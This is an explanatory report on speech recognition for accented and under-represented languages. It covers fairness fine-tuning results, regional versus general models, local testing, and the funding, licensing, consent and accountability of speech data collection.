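$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

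Here $L_g$ is the model's average training error for accent group $g$. In *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) combined this goal with ordinary fine-tuning and two other fairness methods. They tested the mixture on English conversations among speakers with 26 accents. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest WER across accents. SeamlessM4T is a speech and translation model from Meta.

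| Model | Average WER, ordinary | Average WER, mixture | Gap, ordinary | Gap, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 26.7% | 24.1% | 30.1 points | 30.8 points |
| Whisper medium | 31.8% | 28.2% | 47.6 points | 35.3 points |
| Whisper small | 32.9% | 30.3% | 39.4 points | 45.1 points |
| Whisper base | 38.7% | 33.7% | 47.9 points | 59.8 points |
| Whisper tiny | 48.9% | 41.0% | 54.1 points | 57.8 points |
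| SeamlessM4T large | 29.4% | 27.1% | 43.3 points | 37.6 points |
| SeamlessM4T medium | 40.5% | 29.0% | 50.8 points | 29.0 points |

The mixture lowered the average WER of every model but widened the gap in four of the seven. Most of the improvement had already come from ordinary fine-tuning, which cut Whisper large's average WER from 58.3% to 26.7% and its gap from 114 points to 30. These gaps are uncertain because the collection has only 40 hours of speech, so a few unusual speakers could determine which accent scores best or worst.

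*The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at Interspeech 2025, a speech research conference, that aimed to speed up progress on accents and dialects. The test covered 149 languages and a separate set of 93 accents and dialects, and three teams entered five systems. The best result on the accents and dialects was a character error rate of about 38.5%, compared with 68.7% for the organisers' baseline. This is a relative reduction of 44%. The figure of "30.2% lower" in the paper's summary refers to percentage points.

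The improvement over existing software was much smaller. Without any extra training, Whisper large-v3 had a CER of 44.3% on the same test, about six percentage points worse than the winner. Whisper's CER was 28% on varieties of languages in its training data and 60% on the rest, so part of the problem was missing languages rather than unfamiliar dialects. The teams could use almost any data and method, so the competition does not show which remedy produced the improvement.

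Some dialect errors are easier to fix. Recognisers sometimes mistake Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, for Malay or Tamil and transcribe it in the wrong language. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026) presents a small add-on that identifies the language before transcription begins. It was right 97–98% of the time in tests with little training data, and it can learn from fewer than 100 recordings. It does not help when a recogniser correctly identifies Singlish as English but gets the words wrong.

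### Large general models and small regional ones

A small model tuned to one language can compete with a general model more than 20 times its size. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest speech recogniser, which has about 300 million parameters, separately on 11 languages that each had 5–10 hours of transcribed speech. In six of them, the tuned model had a lower character error rate than the largest general model.

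| Language | Small, general | Small, tuned | Largest, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Sorbian | 10.4% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 23.7% | 16.4% | 26.8% |
| Eloyi | 33.5% | 32.5% | 38.9% |
| Luxembourgish | 19.7% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
| Võro | 16.7% | 7.2% | 4.0% |

Tuning took about an hour on 32 graphics processors. If renting each processor costs $3 an hour, that is about $100 per language. Recording ten hours of speech would cost at least $1,000 at DeRenzi and colleagues' prices, so the data would be the larger expense. But an organisation working in 20 languages would have to maintain 20 models.

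Small models are also easier to run on cheap devices. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Omnilingual model needs about 15 gigabytes of memory to load, and the smallest needs about 0.6. A cheap phone can use the large model only by sending the recording to a server, which requires a connection and may add data charges. A small model on the phone can work offline and keeps the recording private.

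Speed matters as well as accuracy when choosing a recogniser, because a slow one makes conversation awkward. PazaBench also measures speed by dividing the length of a recording by the time a model takes to transcribe it. A model that transcribes a minute of speech in six seconds scores 10. The score depends on the hardware, so a developer needs to repeat the measurement on the phones that people will use.

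Microsoft Research's *Paza* (2026) presents three regional models for six Kenyan languages and reports that fine-tuning improved all of them. Microsoft Research built both the models and the leaderboard that ranks them, so an outside test would be useful. In broader comparisons, the leading model depends on the benchmark, with Omnilingual ahead on PazaBench and the regional Sahara-v2 ahead on AfriVox-v2.

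### Testing on local speakers before release

A clinic or farm service cannot tell from a published error rate whether a recogniser will work for its own users. It needs to test the complete tool with the people it expects to serve, including groups that speech collections often miss, such as older women in villages. About 35 speakers per group are enough to detect a 10-point gap in word error rate if speakers vary as much as in Herron and colleagues' example. The service should explain to these speakers how it will use their recordings and get their consent.

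People should test these models by doing real tasks in their own words, on their own phones, where they would normally use the service. Microsoft Research did something close to this when it gave early Kikuyu and Swahili models to farmers. The farmers pointed out which errors disrupted their work most, and the team used their comments in further training.

The test recordings and speakers must stay out of the training data. When *WAXAL* removed speakers who appeared in both the training and test sets, the average WER rose by 2–3 points. The Interspeech organisers went further and kept their test recordings secret. Teams uploaded their models and saw only the final scores, so they could not tune a system to the test. A hospital could test competing suppliers' systems the same way.

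The service should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results, and set the limit for each group rather than for the average. It also needs a separate limit for dangerous mistakes, such as a wrong dose, a wrong address or a missing "not". Ruling out rare mistakes takes more people than measuring WER does. If 60 randomly chosen callers each give one address and the system gets all 60 right, the true error rate could still be almost 5%, because:

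$$(1 - 0.049)^{60} \approx 0.05$$

A system that gets 4.9% of addresses wrong would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. An emergency line would need a much larger trial and a person to confirm every address.

Finally, the service should compare the tool with what people use now, whether that is a human interpreter, a form or nothing. It should keep the test recordings and retest the tool on them after every update, since a supplier's new version can be better on average but worse for one group. Users also need an easy way to reach a person when the recogniser fails, and the trial should check that they can find it.

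## Who should collect the data, own it and set the targets?

Recording more people is the most dependable way to narrow the gap, but companies have little reason to pay for it for most languages. Foundations, governments and a few large technology firms fund much of the work, and their terms partly determine who can use the recordings.

### Why companies leave the gap open

An hour of transcribed speech costs roughly the same whether a language has 200,000 speakers or 200 million, but the larger language has a thousand times as many potential customers. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about 3,000 hours in seven South African languages. At DeRenzi and colleagues' price of at least $100 an hour, it would cost at least $300,000. A grant from the Gates Foundation and a gift from Meta paid for it. Google funded WAXAL, which took three years, according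 to IT-Online.

A company that pays for recordings also has trouble keeping the benefit to itself. If it publishes them, its rivals can use them, and if it keeps them private, the next developer has to record the same language again. Many speakers already use their phones in a dominant language, so the company may have them as customers anyway. These arguments rest on economic reasoning rather than sales figures, but they fit the advantage that Occhini and colleagues found for official languages, since governments buy software in those languages.

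Researchers have weak incentives too. According to the 2024 presidential address to the ACL, the main academic society for language technology, reviewers dismiss papers that do careful, detailed work on one language as uninteresting. This is one speaker's complaint, not a count of rejected papers.

### Sixty organisations and a five-year goal

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations jointly committed to a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI by talking or writing in those languages (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, African and Indian research groups, UNICEF and Senegal's telecommunications ministry. Meta, which built Omnilingual ASR, is not on the list.

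They plan to work in four areas:

1. shared data under open licences
2. benchmarks that track progress
3. models and applications that any developer can use
4. safe delivery that protects privacy, consent and data sovereignty, meaning a community's control over data that comes from it

The signatories gave themselves a year to design the coalition's structure and governance. A secretariat will track each signatory's promises, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), and the foundation may encourage partners to fill larger gaps. But a signatory could keep a promise to publish 1,000 hours of speech without anyone getting a working tool.

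The first and fourth areas may also conflict, because an open licence lets anyone use the recordings, while data sovereignty can mean refusing some users. In its full text, the Gates Foundation asks for non-proprietary data to be open to every builder and for value to return to communities through local ownership. It does not say which matters more when a community wants to refuse a company access.

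Google had announced its own programme six days earlier. In *AI for everyone in every language*, James Manyika (2026), a senior vice president at Google, describes a move beyond translating text to models that understand languages as people actually express them. He told the Associated Press that developers need speech data on the dialects within each language. Google is also funding Project Vaani, which aims to record over 150,000 hours of speech from speakers in every district of India, about 45 times as much as Meta commissioned for 348 languages.

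Google's ownership rules vary by project. In WAXAL, African universities and other partners own the recordings and have released them under licences that allow commercial use, according to TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa’s 2,000 languages*. These licences limit the owners' control, because they can't refuse a user who follows the terms. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project with tighter control, where Google doesn't own the recordings either. An Indigenous committee advises on how to govern them, and the project is looking for rules that would let Indigenous people decide on future uses. Google Research also lists web data and video transcripts among its sources, and the people in those videos may not know that Google uses them.

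### Open data for every builder

Marivate and colleagues released Swivuriso under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy the data, change it and sell products based on it, provided they credit the creators. A start-up in Johannesburg can train a recogniser on the recordings without negotiating, and outsiders can check the error rates it publishes. Marivate and colleagues point out that restricted collections are often hardest to obtain for researchers in poorer countries. WAXAL had over 4,000 downloads within days of its release.

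Critics object that the same licence terms help some users far more than others. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl*, compares a researcher in Nairobi with a multinational technology company. Both get the same licence, but the company has the computers, staff and money to turn the recordings into a product quickly, and it can win the local market before a local firm finishes its own. Melissa Omino, who helped write an alternative licence, says communities want to share but openness in its present form harms them. Tarkowski's argument is based mostly on the economics of AI, not on cases of local firms that lost their market.

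A defender of open data could answer that keeping recordings from a large company does not give a small one more computers. Speakers may also lose out if the most widely used assistants never support their language. The second point is weaker if the large company would have agreed to pay for the recordings.

### Te Hiku Media and control by the community

Te Hiku Media is a Māori organisation in New Zealand that has supported the Māori language for more than 30 years. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech for the organisation in ten days, according to *Power to the People?* (2022). The community then had to stop companies from obtaining the data. It insisted that any technology built with the recordings must directly and primarily benefit Māori.

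The presentation *Kaitiakitanga* credits the project's success to an Indigenous organisation leading both the data collection and the development of a speech recogniser. If people record more readily for an organisation they trust, community control can increase the supply of data as well as restrict its use. One project without a comparison can't prove this, but recording 300 hours in ten days is very fast.

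Te Hiku objects to simply publishing the data because it thinks most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods, while others could use the data to colonise Māori again in digital form. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, made a related argument in November 2026. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports her view that information is a living treasure, which people look after but do not own. She fears that its value will leave the community if big technology companies get it.

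A licence cannot control recordings that are already on the web. *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* points to an article in which Te Hiku Media calls OpenAI's Whisper a case study in colonisation. Te Hiku's refusal protects its own 300 hours, and perhaps the quality advantage they give it, but another company can still teach a model some Māori from public audio. Te Hiku tries to limit this by forbidding people to use Kaituhi, its transcription tool, to build Māori datasets or language models.

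### Licences written for African languages

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) is meant to combine open access with some control. It lets people in Africa and other developing countries use data on terms like those of an ordinary open licence. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider has specified, such as money, access to computers or training for local researchers. The Esethu licence, which NOODL inspired, requires non-African companies to pay a fee.

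| Licence | Example | Commercial use | What the user owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY 4.0 | Swivuriso | Open to anyone | Credit |
| NOODL | DhoNam, speech in Dholuo | Open to anyone who meets the terms | Credit, the same licence on adaptations, and a benefit if in a high-income country |
| Esethu | ViXSD, speech in isiXhosa | By separate agreement | A fee, waived for African entities |

The people who helped create the DhoNam dataset chose the NOODL licence themselves, in workshops. In an April 2026 assessment, Tarkowski counted only this one dataset under the licence, though *Mafoko* (2025), which presents a collection of South African terminology, also adopts it. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned the assessment, and Mozilla projects had supported the licence's development, but Tarkowski is frank about the licence's faults.

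The Nwulite Obodo licence sorts users by national income. American AI companies owed something under it but Chinese ones did not, because China did not count as high-income. Individuals can also be hard to classify. CIPIT, which helped draft the licence, describes the favoured user in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* as a citizen and resident of a developing country, which might exclude a Kenyan developer living in London. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) classifies companies instead. It counts a business as African if it is registered and headquartered in Africa, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African.

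Enforcement is harder, because a finished model does not show which recordings it was trained on, and a university in Kenya may not be able to afford a lawsuit against a company in California. A careless company may therefore use the data for free, when a cautious one would obey the licence or avoid the data. NOODL's creators rely partly on outreach and education. They also consider it useful in itself for a company to have to contact a community, because it must then deal with the people whose language it wants to use.

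Funders also limit the choice of licence. Chijioke Okorie, who designed NOODL with Omino, says that the organisations paying for African datasets typically require CC0, under which creators give up nearly all their rights. Okorie and Vukosi Marivate both worked on NOODL and on Swivuriso, yet Swivuriso has a standard open licence. Its creators say they wanted openness but concede that the choice also shows the shortcomings of standard licences for African languages. They do not say whether their funders asked for this licence.

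### Does every community want these tools?

Both camps assume that somebody should build the recogniser. In *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024), Steven Bird, who works with an Indigenous community in northern Australia, doubts this for most languages. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the study of software that handles language.) Bird counts about 500 languages with institutional support. The other 6,500 or so are mainly oral, and their speakers use a shared "contact language" with outsiders. He argues that developers should build speech recognition and machine translation for the contact languages and approach the oral ones differently. Meta's recogniser covers more than 1,600 languages, so at least 1,100 of them fall outside Bird's 500.

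In the abstract of a talk on the same subject, Bird also criticises companies, saying they extract large amounts of speech and in return deliver a standard set of tools centred on writing. A transcript is of little use to people who don't read or write the language it is in. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) draws on Bird's earlier work to argue that assuming all communities want the same technology takes power away from them.

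There is evidence that some communities want language technology. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) reports that most respondents welcomed technology for their own languages, but also strongly wished to take part in developing it. *Not always about you* (2022) describes two endangered-language communities that set out to build speech recognisers. One had gathered about 60 hours of audio from radio stations and a studio. The other started with no government support and no data, and had severe difficulty collecting any. People who agree to discuss language technology may be keener on it than their neighbours, so these examples don't show what most communities want.

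Tools in a contact language can also fail to reach the people who most need help. In the parts of Mozambique that CLEAR Global described, most women do not understand Portuguese. Bird could answer that a widely spoken regional language would serve these women better than Portuguese or a separate tool for every village. Bird's approach also makes dialects more important, because people speak a contact language with their own accent and grammar. Google's work on Aboriginal English fits this approach.

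The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Bird's argument is a good reason for developers to ask a community what it wants before recording anyone, but not to turn away a community that asks for a recogniser.

### Consent, payment and withdrawal

A voice can identify the speaker, and software can imitate it, so agreeing to be recorded is only part of consent. Speakers also need to know who will receive the recording, what those people may do with it and whether anyone can get it back. Most of Liang and Wassink's participants were willing to give voice samples, but that does not mean they would accept whatever terms they were offered.

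Rongo, Te Hiku Media's app for practising Māori pronunciation, processes recordings on the user's phone, and Te Hiku receives them only if the user chooses to share them. Under the app's licence, sharing makes Te Hiku the kaitiaki, or guardian, of the recordings and related data such as pronunciation scores. Te Hiku may then use them to improve its services, including its speech recogniser, and for Māori-led research on pronunciation. It promises to use them only in ways that fit its values and help revitalise, preserve or promote the language.

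Those terms are clear about choice and purpose, but they don't cover payment or how users can withdraw a recording after sharing it. Users therefore have to trust Te Hiku's judgement of what benefits the language, and some may, with good reason, trust it more than they would a foreign company.

Swivuriso's speakers signed consent contracts and were paid at rates that varied by language. The team told them not to mention personal details, and it encrypted their identifying information and stored it separately. It also published a statement against voice cloning, but the dataset's CC BY 4.0 license permits use for any purpose, so a speaker may have to rely on privacy law to stop someone from copying their voice.

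Removing names only partly protects the speakers in a small collection. ViXSD has only eight speakers, and its published details include age range, gender, education and location. Someone who knows one of the eight could probably recognise them from these details alone.

Esethu's commercial agreement is more specific about money. Clause 5.2 requires the parties to spend all proceeds on further datasets in isiXhosa or, if they agree, other African languages. Rajab and colleagues say the speakers received a fair rate, but not how much it was. The published clauses give those speakers no share of later sales, so they would earn more only if the project hired them again, although their community might gain from the new data.

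The expected income also looks too optimistic. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the collection from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume monthly revenue of 1% of the original cost, growing by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months that comes to:

$$3 \times (1 + 1.2 + 1.2^2 + 1.2^3)\% \approx 16\%$$

At the original cost per hour, 16% would pay for fewer than two more hours. To reach 893 hours, the project would need far more revenue or far cheaper recordings. Rajab and colleagues do not explain the difference. Licence fees may be a fair way to share income from a successful dataset, but this calculation gives no reason to expect that they can replace grants.

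Withdrawing a recording becomes harder at each stage. Before release, a project can delete the file. After an open release, it can remove the recording from its own site but cannot recall downloaded copies. A project that gives access only to registered users could at least tell them to delete their copies. Once a developer has trained a model, the recording has influenced parameters that thousands of other recordings also shaped, and the sure way to remove its effect is to retrain the model without it. An honest consent form would explain this and give speakers a date after which they can no longer fully withdraw.

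A traditional story may belong to a family or a whole community, in which case one speaker's signed consent is not enough to let outsiders use it. Okorie found in workshops that many people working on language technology used open licences without fully understanding them. If the people making datasets misunderstand the terms, they are unlikely to explain them well to speakers.

Governments also collect data. *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026) reports that Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for models of the country's languages. A government may keep more control of the data within the country than a foreign company would, but a small minority might not trust its government with its recordings.

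### Who has to publish error rates?

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring separate performance figures for different speakers. Providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and asylum decisions, must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for the particular groups it is meant for. Those groups could include speakers of a dialect, but the provision does not mention dialects or set a maximum error rate, and providers could dispute when group figures are "appropriate".

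A public body can demand more in a contract. The Ohio emergency centre, for example, could have refused to buy until its supplier reported error rates for each language, with separate tests for everyday Arabic and for Nepali written in Latin letters.

AI laboratories publish some results voluntarily, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o in five African languages. But Metzger and colleagues found that developers of speech recognisers seldom report results for different accents. A company that chooses its own tests can leave out the groups its product serves badly. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly told the Associated Press that the company's products "lag in many African languages", which is candid but gives buyers nothing they can check.

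### What a verifiable target would state

The September commitment has a date and a number of people, but no starting point, error rate or definition of being "able to use" a tool. A company could add a language to a menu and count all its speakers, however badly the tool worked. A better count would be:

$$R = \sum_i N_i\,a_i\,s_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of people who speak language $i$, $a_i$ is the share with a suitable device and connection, and $s_i$ is the share of those who can complete a set of useful tasks. If 60% of a language's 10 million speakers have access and half of those can complete the tasks, the tool serves 3 million people. The signatories acknowledge that access to electricity, connectivity and cheap devices will limit how many people benefit.

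Setting targets by number of people also favours large languages. In Joshi and colleagues' classification, the 28 languages with a strong web presence but little labelled data have more speakers than the 2,191 with virtually no data. The coalition could get almost a third of the way to 3.4 billion people with those 28 alone. Starting with them might be sensible, but a published list of languages would show which speakers have to wait.

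A verifiable target for one language might be: "By September 2031, at least 80% of adult Dholuo speakers with a basic smartphone, and at least 70% of women over 50, can get a correct spoken answer to a health question." Testing random samples of 400 speakers and 100 women over 50 would measure the first share to within about four percentage points and the second to within about nine. The target would also need a 2026 baseline. Recognition, the answer and the synthetic voice would need separate scores so that developers could see which part had failed.

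The tester should not be a company whose model is being tested, and developers should not see the recordings in advance. A community can let an independent tester use its recordings without releasing them to everyone, so here community control and public accountability can work together. The count should also include a category for communities that have declined to take part. Otherwise the coalition would have to record their refusal as a failure, and its members would have a reason to keep pressing them to participate.
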